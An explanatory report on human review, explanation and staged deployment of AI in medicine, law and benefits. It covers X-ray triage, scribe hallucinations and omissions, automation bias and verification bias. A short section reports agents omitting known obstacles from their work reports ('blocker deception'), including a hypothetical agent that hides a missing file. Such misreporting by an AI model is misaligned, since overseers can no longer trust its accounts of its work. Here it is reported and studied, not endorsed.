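# Human Review and Explanation in the Staged Deployment of AI for High-Stakes Decisions

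## What review, explanation and staged deployment mean

Human review of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can change or reject it. Hospitals, law firms, benefits agencies and other organisations that make high-stakes decisions usually review everything a new system produces at first, then review less as evidence about it builds up. This gradual reduction in review is called staged deployment. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output, and demand for explanations tends to grow as review decreases.

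### One X-ray, four stages

Chest X-rays make a useful example because hospitals take so many of them and most are normal. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, report more than 8 million a year in England, and a lung cancer incidence of 1.4% among those requested in primary care. Suppose a family doctor sends a man with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. Software analyses the image and, depending on the product, marks a suspicious region, names the finding, or moves the X-ray up the queue for a radiologist, the specialist doctor who writes the formal report. How people use that output depends on the stage of deployment.

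In a silent trial, which hospitals often call shadow mode, the AI runs on live cases but its outputs go into a log that the people making decisions cannot see. A radiologist reads the man's X-ray as before, and staff later compare the AI's outputs with the radiologists' reports or the patients' eventual diagnoses. Bramley and colleagues ran their software this way at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester in June and July 2024, on 13,802 consecutive X-rays from family doctors. The software could report up to 124 different findings. To help decide which of these should move an X-ray up the queue, they also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. Prioritising 18 findings would have caught 90.8% of the cancers while flagging about 11% of the family doctors' X-rays. Prioritising 41 would have caught 97.3% and flagged 38%. A group of clinicians chose 32, which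 would have caught 95.9% and flagged 22%. This testing could not harm patients, but it also could not show whether the software finds tumours that radiologists miss, because the cancer set left out every case in which the original report described no abnormality.

Full review is the stage at which a person approves every AI output before it takes effect. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a public clinic in Singapore that has worked in roughly this way since January 2025. The patient's doctor opens the X-ray and sees a heat map over the image and a table of possible abnormalities beside it. If the AI labels the X-ray normal, the doctor can look at it, agree, and send the patient home at once. If the AI labels it abnormal, a radiologist reports it the same day. The doctor can overrule either label.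 A radiologist still reports every X-ray eventually, and the clinic can call a patient back if the radiologist sees something that the AI and the doctor missed. This is not quite full review, because the AI's label changes an X-ray's place in the queue before anyone has approved the label.

Under sampled review, outputs take effect without prior approval, and people check a sample of them along with the cases that the AI refers to them. If the software rates the man's X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the final report and sends it to his doctor. A radiologist sees the X-ray only if it falls in the sample. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a product that reports only the X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to the hospital's radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest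 X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI classes as normal, because removing the human report also removes the usual discrepancy audits. This arrangement is still only a proposal in the United Kingdom, where the rules require a human to sign off each report.

The last stage is action without routine review, in which people monitor summary figures instead of reading the cases the AI has cleared. In the newest example, from breast screening, the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Medical devices need this certification in the European Union. Vara says that its monitoring system tracks each site's hardware, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when those signals go outside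 set limits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the certificate tested radiologists reading with AI support, not the AI working alone.

Much of the literature uses other names for these stages. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls them silent deployment, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and automated use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks only at aggregate performance. Poursoltan and colleagues also warn that the stages need not follow one another, and that full review may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses.

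A stage gate is the evidence required before a deployment can move to its next stage. Utah is trying a version of this in a pilot of an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

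### Scores and sentences

The X-ray software's classification usually rests on a score, and someone has to choose the score at which an X-ray counts as abnormal. The Singapore team lowered this threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 so that the AI would miss fewer abnormal X-rays, and accepted more false positives. A false positive is a problem, match or finding that the AI reports but that is not there. The opposite error is an omission, something true and important that the AI output leaves out, including a case it should have flagged. An omission is the AI's failure, whatever the reviewer does next. Since each classification is either right or wrong, a hospital that knows the true diagnoses can count both kinds of error over thousands of cases and adjust the threshold.

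A system's performance is harder to measure once people act on its scores. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the predicted harm never happens and the warning looks mistaken. Poursoltan and colleagues note that a system's measured performance can fall for this reason even while it helps patients.

A system that generates text has no decision threshold to adjust. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a system that drafted reports in a 12-hospital health system for radiologists to turn into final ones. A draft can be mostly right and still omit a small nodule or contain a hallucination, which is content that the AI presents as fact but its sources do not support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that the patient never had. The reviewer therefore has to check each statement against the image and the records. Omissions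 are harder to catch than hallucinations because the reviewer has no sentence to check and must already know what a complete report would contain. Measuring the system's performance also takes more work, because someone has to grade whole documents against a reference or a scoring guide, and competent graders may disagree.

### What a check is for

A person who checks an AI's report on an X-ray may be trying to correct errors in that case, to measure how well the system performs, or to take responsibility for the decision. An arrangement that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another, yet organisations often talk as if one reviewer did all three at once.

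To correct a decision, someone has to see the case in time to change it. Reviewing a sample therefore does very little to help individual patients, as the Manchester figures show. Bramley and colleagues estimated that, with 32 findings prioritised, the software would leave about 10,800 X-rays unflagged, with six cancers among them. If radiologists read only a random 5% of those X-rays, the chance that they would see none of the six cancers is nearly three in four. The hospital might still learn something about the system's error rate from the sample.

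A log of what reviewers did while correcting cases is not enough to measure how well an AI performs. When a doctor barely edits a draft, the draft may have been accurate or the doctor may have skimmed it. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors were human errors. Someone therefore has to determine who was right in these disagreements before anyone can say how good the AI is. The same person can correct cases and contribute to measurement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides individual outputs and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who oversee the system as a whole.

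Responsibility is the purpose an organisation can most easily fake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces this purpose to debates over autonomous weapons, where a human must authorise consequential actions, and the duty to prevent harm to aviation. A signature formally satisfies the authorisation requirement, but a reviewer with twenty seconds per case and no practical power to refuse is not exercising judgement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) accordingly denies that rubber-stamping is meaningful oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further and argues that a nominal human in the loop can help an organisation avoid accountability for a flawed system.

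In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give a longer list of roles, including protecting the dignity of the person affected and keeping the system resilient. They advise policymakers to decide which role they want the human to play, and then regulate the human and the machine together as one system. For a hospital, that would mean asking how many wrong decisions remain after review (the residual error), as well as how accurate the AI is by itself.

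### What automation does to the person watching it

Psychologists worried about human reviewers long before AI reached hospitals. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. But skills fade without practice, so after years of watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. An operator who takes over also lacks the detailed sense of the plant's current state that comes from running it by hand.

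Watching is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but she noted that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Designers now have more elaborate versions of the log, such as cognitive forcing steps, which make the reviewer think independently, for example by recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

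Her most serious objection was that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check that its decisions are good. She called this "an impossible task". The argument is strongest where the computer is better in every respect. It is weaker for an X-ray, where a doctor may have information that the software lacks, such as that the patient smokes or has lost weight.

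In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignored how rare the real problem was. The present-day terms are overreliance, which is accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct AI output. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Experiments have since measured how much harm this bias does.

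The X-ray deployments show why disuse is a real risk. In the Manchester estimates, the chosen setting produced about 22 false flags for every cancer caught. The Singapore software sorted 410 of 587 X-rays as abnormal over ten weeks. Doctors there told Kuang and colleagues that it tended to "overcall", so they preferred to wait for the radiologist. They were more willing to act when it sorted an X-ray as normal. This may be close to calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the AI's reliability on the kind of case at hand, but interviews alone cannot establish whether the doctors' trust matched it.

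### Who needs the explanation

Bainbridge also argued that operators can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if it uses methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the decision back to the point of disagreement. Clinicians can seldom do this now. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes them as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, often with limited insight into how the AI reached its conclusion. Doctors found the Singapore heat map useful for locating a single abnormality, but one complained that he could not make a decision when the whole map lit up.

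A heat map is of little use to the man with the cough. Nash and colleagues want patients to know when AI has generated their report, what the tool's limits are, who is responsible for the diagnosis, and how to get a radiologist's opinion if they are worried. A benefits claimant would also need to know which facts counted against the claim, because one of them may be false and the claimant may be the only person able to notice.

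An auditor later reviews many cases to check whether the system fails more often for some patients, at some sites or after a software update. Even a well-written explanation of a single output helps little with this. Auditors need records of inputs, outputs, versions and subsequent corrections. Oxipit offers its customers a dashboard for tracing what the software has done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when AI agents carry out long, multi-step tasks, reviewers need a record of actions, because a record of predictions does not show what happened.

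An explanation is useful to the reviewer, the patient or the auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could persuade a radiologist to accept a mistake, or lead a claimant to dispute a fact that played no part in the decision.

### The reasoning behind the stages

A hospital that installs a new AI system knows how it performed elsewhere but not how it will perform locally, and the two can differ widely. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Specificity, the share of normal X-rays that the AI correctly clears, ranged from 28% to 100%. Different products and different ways of choosing patients explain some of the spread, but a hospital still could not tell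 from these figures what specificity to expect for its own patients, so people check every output at first.

Later, if the results are good, nobody redoes the case, so a radiologist who might have noticed a faint shadow on an X-ray never sees it. Without that check, any grounds for believing the X-ray is normal must come from the system's record on similar cases and whatever explanation it can produce for this one.

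That argument depends on two assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that people who review every output find most of the errors. If they do not, their record of agreement with the system makes it look safer than it is, and the hospital may use that record to justify reviewing less. The second is that an explanation can help someone tell a right output from a wrong one without redoing the work.

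## The errors that review has to catch

Whether reviewers who check every output find most of the errors depends first on where the errors are. A reviewer can open the particular case that has a false positive, and can read a hallucination in the output, although recognising it means consulting another document. An omission leaves the reviewer no particular case to open and no text to read.

### False positives

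Many false positives occur because the event being screened for is rare. For example, a benefits agency might use AI to screen 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. If the AI flags 500 claims and 160 of them are fraudulent, it has wrongly flagged only 340 of the 9,800 honest claims, or about 3.5%. But 68% of the flags are wrong, because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones.

An investigator checks a flag by opening the claim and comparing it with evidence that should support the accusation, such as payroll records, or by phoning the claimant. This is slow, but the investigator knows which 500 claims to open and roughly what to look for in each. If the agency checks flags before acting on them, false positives mostly take up staff time and cause honest claimants some delay and worry. Without that check, the agency decides against honest claimants because of a mistaken flag.

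Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraud and, in many cases, to issue the finding of fraud without human involvement. MiDAS was rule-based software, far simpler than current AI. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and one of its methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 a week for all thirteen weeks, including those spent unemployed. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and could automatically find fraud if the person didn't reply. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

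Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the state's later review found 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the system made alone were wrong. People had some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped, but the staff let through nearly 10,000 false accusations. An employer's week-by-week pay figures would probably have cleared many of these claimants. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

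A false positive gives the person affected a reason to complain. The Michigan claimants knew they had not committed fraud, and those who received the notice in time could appeal. A patient whose tumour the software missed, however, does not know that it made a mistake.

### Hallucinations

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and a likely statement can be false. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives examples from summaries of thrombectomy reports, which describe the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. Four small models hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on, and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. According to the researchers, such reports repeat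 sides and vessel names so often that the models combine them wrongly.

A document's template can also lead a model to invent content. AI scribes turn the audio of a consultation into a medical note, and *AI Scribing* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists "templated fabrications" among their hardest errors to catch. A note normally has a section for the physical examination, and a model may fill it with the usual normal findings even though nobody examined the patient. These invented findings look like those in thousands of genuine notes. Fitzgerald also warns that a polished note feels more accurate than it is.

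Sometimes the user supplies the false statement. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases. A reviewer who compares the output only with the request would find that the two agree.

To check a statement in a clinical note, a reviewer has to find the matching passage in the recording or transcript. Searching for the topic is not enough, because a common kind of hallucination reverses what the patient said. For example, the patient denies having chest pain, but the note lists chest pain as a symptom. Both documents mention chest pain, so the reviewer will see the error only by comparing the two sentences.

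In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of prompts and workflows. Doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence and found that the transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They judged that 84 of the 191 could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells an AI scribe, though their method is unusually open to checking.

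That 1.47% is the bottom of a wide range. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, published hallucination rates run up to 61.6%. The rates cover different models and tasks, and they are counted in different units. A rate of 1.47% per sentence comes to about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. If these errors were independent, about a third of the notes would contain at least one, so a brochure could report the same performance as 1.5% of sentences and a critical article could report it as 35% of notes.

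Studies often don't measure errors. Only two of the 11 studies in the Alzheimer's review measured hallucinations or errors. One counted invented scores on a short test of memory and thinking, and found three from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2, an older open model. The other found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a similar gap in a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two of those studies tested a model on data from an outside institution, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

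#### Invented citations in court

Law has the best public record of hallucinations, because opposing lawyers and judges look citations up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 such decisions as of the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company.

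The total tripled in under ten months, which shows that warnings have not solved the problem. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that it has persisted through standing orders from courts, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The total cannot show how often AI invents a citation, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, and some may come from judges checking more.

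Specialised legal tools retrieve real documents before they answer, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Their tests date from 2024, so current products may do better.

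The second kind takes much longer to catch. A lawyer can expose an invented case within a minute by searching for its name in a legal database, but has to read a real case to see whether it has been misrepresented. Charlotin lists a November 2025 decision of the UK's Upper Tribunal, *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, with one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones, so checking only that each case existed would have caught one of the five problems. Charlotin also records that the decision led to a referral to the lawyer's regulator.

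#### The match that never took place

An opponent in court has good reason to check for errors, but nobody checked the report that West Midlands Police gave a local safety group in autumn 2025. The force was advising the group on whether to let supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The group barred the visiting supporters.

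The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of Parliament that the force had not used AI and that the error came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He stepped down after a report on the force's handling of the match. *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) calls the report "damning". In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff, and had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence.

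The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026) shows that the match Copilot invented was only one of the report's flaws, and the supporters might have been banned without it. Still, anyone with a fixture list could have found this error in a minute or two. Officers could read and change the report, but apparently none of them traced the claim to a source before the safety group relied on it. Afterwards, the force could not at first correctly identify where the claim had come from, which also matters to anyone trying to contest such a decision.

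### Omissions

Omissions can occur at several points. An image classifier may give a small tumour a score just below the threshold. A scribe's speech recognition may miss a sentence, and Shryock (2025), in *Are AI scribes safe?*, reports that transcription accuracy differs between groups of patients, so some patients' histories may be less complete than others. A summary has to leave out most of its source, and the model may misjudge what matters. Fitzgerald distinguishes these errors from gaps in what people gave the tool. If a doctor feels a lump and never mentions it aloud, improving the model will not put it in the note, and comparing the note with the recording will not reveal the omission.

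To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the whole source and decide whether each item belongs in the output. Asgari and colleagues' doctors also did this, reading transcripts that contained 49,590 sentences, nearly four times as many as the notes. They judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of these sentences, or 3.45%. Most of the omissions were minor, but 286 could have affected care. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious (44% against 17%), but there were more than three times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the notes perfectly but never read the transcripts for missing material would have caught 84 of the 370 serious errors.

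Doctors who review their own notes have an advantage over that imaginary reviewer because they were in the room, but they must still rely on memory. Patel, a physician who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, describes a study at the American hospital group MedStar Health in which 70% of AI scribes' notes contained errors, with an average of 2.9 per note. Omissions were the most common type. Patel points out that a clinician would have to remember everything from a 15-minute visit to catch them, on a day with 20 more patients.

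The largest recent comparison of AI scribes with people had similar results. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington presented it at the American College of Physicians' meeting in April 2026. Eleven AI tools and 18 people wrote notes on five standardised primary care cases from the US Veterans Health Administration, and 30 raters scored the notes (HealthDay, 2026). The raters did not know which notes came from AI. The AI notes scored lower in all five cases, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). Melillo, who covered the meeting, reports that they also scored lower in all 10 areas of quality. Thoroughness, organisation and usefulness were among the weakest areas (UW Medicine, 2026).

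Notes with many omissions would probably score low on thoroughness, but a quality score does not measure how many facts were missing or whether any patient would have been harmed. Five cases is also a very small sample, and people writing notes for a study may take more care than a doctor at the end of a long clinic. Even so, the gap is large, and it appeared across a range of products. Reddy wants organisations to evaluate scribes before, during and after their introduction.

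Average ratings can hide the poor notes that review most needs to catch. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared AI and physician versions of the notes that emergency doctors write when a patient moves to a hospital ward. The AI notes averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, close to the physicians' 4.16, but 8% of the AI notes' ratings were only 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes.

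Better system design can reduce both omissions and hallucinations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared advice on treating acute stroke from single models with advice from a framework in which several AI agents divide up the reasoning. The framework lowered the average omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5% and the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6%. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both cases. These rates are much higher than those for GPT-4's notes, probably in part because recommending a treatment leaves more room for error than writing down a conversation.

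#### What an agent leaves out of its report

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and then reports on its work, often to someone who watched none of it. Suppose a finance office asks an agent to add up a year of payments from twelve monthly files. One file is missing, so the agent adds up the other eleven and presents the total without mentioning the missing month. Every figure in the report may be correct, and no statement in it is invented. The reviewer would have to open the folder or read the agent's log of actions to discover the problem, and would have little reason to do either.

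OpenAI tests its models for this behaviour. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A missing file is one example of such an obstacle. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

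A scribe may leave out a symptom because its speech recognition never picked it up, but these agents had met the obstacle and still did not report it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of these problems "blocker deception". The newer models did worse than their predecessor, which is evidence against the hope that omissions will fade simply because models improve. People who delegate the longest tasks are the most exposed, because they would have to redo the most work to check.

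### Why checking only the flags misleads

In the benefits example, investigators opened the 500 flagged claims. Suppose they judge every one correctly, dismissing 340 and confirming 160. The full picture, which the agency cannot see, is this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,460 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

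The investigators have removed every false positive, but they have missed 40 fraudulent claims because the AI never flagged them and nobody opened them. The agency's records now contain 160 known frauds, all of which the AI found. The AI's sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims it detects, therefore appears to be 100%, although it is actually 160 out of 200, or 80%.

Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences which cases people verify. Investigating the flagged claims more carefully does not correct it. The agency could assign three investigators to each of the 500 and would still calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

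Begg and Greenes set out a correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. It estimates the share of true cases separately among flagged and unflagged cases, then weights each share by the size of its group:

sensitivity = (F × p) ÷ (F × p + U × q)

Here F is the share of all claims that the AI flags (0.05), and p is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent (0.32). U is the share of all claims that the AI does not flag (0.95), and q is the share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent (about 0.0042). The formula gives 0.016 ÷ 0.020, or 80%. The agency already knows F, p and U, but it can learn q only by opening some of the unflagged claims.

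If investigators opened a random 950 of the 9,500 unflagged claims, they would expect to find about four frauds and, having checked a tenth of the group, would estimate that it held about 40. This estimate is rough, because finding four would be consistent with anything from about a dozen to about 100 missed frauds, which puts sensitivity between 62% and 93%. It would still rule out the 100% in the agency's records, and a later decision to reduce review would need evidence of this kind. The sample has to be random because, although investigators would probably catch more fraud by opening the claims that looked most suspicious, multiplying that result by ten would overstate the total in the group.

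The same bias affects evidence from real deployments, which is why the Manchester X-ray study could not reveal tumours that both the radiologist and the software would miss. Charlotin's database has a similar limit. *AI Hallucination Cases* states that it does not track all fake citations in court filings. An invented case will not appear there if neither the judge nor the other side looked it up. A brief whose AI-written argument left out the most damaging precedent will not appear either, unless it also contained a hallucination.

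A log of doctors' edits to an AI scribe's notes can be skewed in the same way, even though the scribe flags nothing. Doctors will delete a symptom the patient never had because they see it on the screen, but they will add a missing one only if they remember it. Hallucinations may then look like the main problem in the log, and omissions may look rare, when the reverse is true. To find out how common omissions are, someone has to take a random sample of visits and check whether what is in each transcript made it into the note, as Asgari and colleagues' doctors did.

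## How many AI errors human reviewers find

Reviewers correct some of an AI system's errors and introduce some of their own. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. The residual error, which is the share of decisions still wrong after review, is then:

residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

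The first part of the formula is the AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the totals would be:

| AI error rate | AI errors missed | Errors the reviewer adds | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000 errors) | 400 | 180 | 580 (5.8%) |
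| 5% (500 errors) | 200 | 190 | 390 (3.9%) |
| 1% (100 errors) | 40 | 198 | 238 (2.4%) |

Review improves the first two systems but more than doubles the error rate of the third, although the reviewer is equally good in every row. The third system is the most accurate, so the reviewer has few errors to correct and 9,900 correct outputs that they might wrongly change. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate exceeds w ÷ (w + d), which is about 3.2% for these values of d and w.

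Better detection alone would not solve this problem, because a reviewer who caught all 100 of the third system's errors would still add 198 new ones. A reviewer who catches 60% reduces the total number of errors only by spoiling fewer than about one in 165 correct outputs. An organisation that keeps full review of a very accurate system as a precaution may therefore be making its decisions worse, and it will not know unless it measures w.

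The formula counts every error equally, but some errors are more serious than others. If the 60 corrected errors in the last row were missed tumours and the 198 new errors were unnecessary second scans, many hospitals would accept the extra scans to find the tumours. Review of that system does more good than harm if a typical corrected error is more than 3.3 times as serious as a typical new one.

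A reviewer's d and w change with the task, the time available for each case and the reviewer's experience. They also tend to rise together, because a reviewer who becomes suspicious of the AI overrides it more often, whether it is right or wrong. Most of the experiments concern d, which researchers can estimate by planting errors and counting how often people correct them.

### Wrong suggestions and missed cancers

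The best-known estimates come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

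| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Residual error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column shows the formula's result for an AI error rate of 30% (12 in 40). Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point, and even they gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

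These figures probably overstate the problem for routine screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of deployed systems, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The scoring also counted radiologists as wrong if they chose a neighbouring category, even where both categories would lead to the same care. And the comparison between right and wrong suggestions does not show how these radiologists would have rated the same mammograms with no suggestion.

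A smaller experiment on brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Experience reduced the AI's influence more here than in the mammography experiment, though with only 30 readings in each group, the difference between the studies may be due to chance.

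Both experiments tested AI suggestions that something was present or was worse than it looked. Reviewers may be more easily misled when the AI fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. In the formula, d was 39% when it could have been 71%, because the lack of a prompt led the readers to search less carefully. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

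### Wrong advice from a language model

A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but a language model often gives a whole diagnosis and an argument for it. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how physicians handle such advice, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

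Three graders who did not know the group assignments scored each physician's diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and in 76.1% with the planted errors.

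Those averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where first-choice accuracy dropped by about 29 points, to about 60%. A d of about 60% would be much higher than most of the radiologists achieved. But these physicians had more than twelve minutes for each case, which few reviewers get.

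The trial may show only how wrong information affects diagnosis, whatever its source. Physicians might have done just as badly if they had read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter. The trial cannot rule this out, because its two groups received advice of different quality from the same source. Testing it would require another control group that received the same three errors, word for word, but was told they came from a human colleague. If that group scored as low as the group given flawed AI advice, the harm would come from wrong information in general, and if it scored higher, the difference would measure automation bias. A group given no advice would show whether the flawed AI advice was worse than none.

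One experiment has compared the two sources, and its result supports the objection. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and Sánchez reports that it impaired their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. This changes little for a hospital estimating d, since the physicians miss the errors either way. It matters more for the choice of remedy, because warnings about AI would do little to change a habit of accepting advice from anyone.

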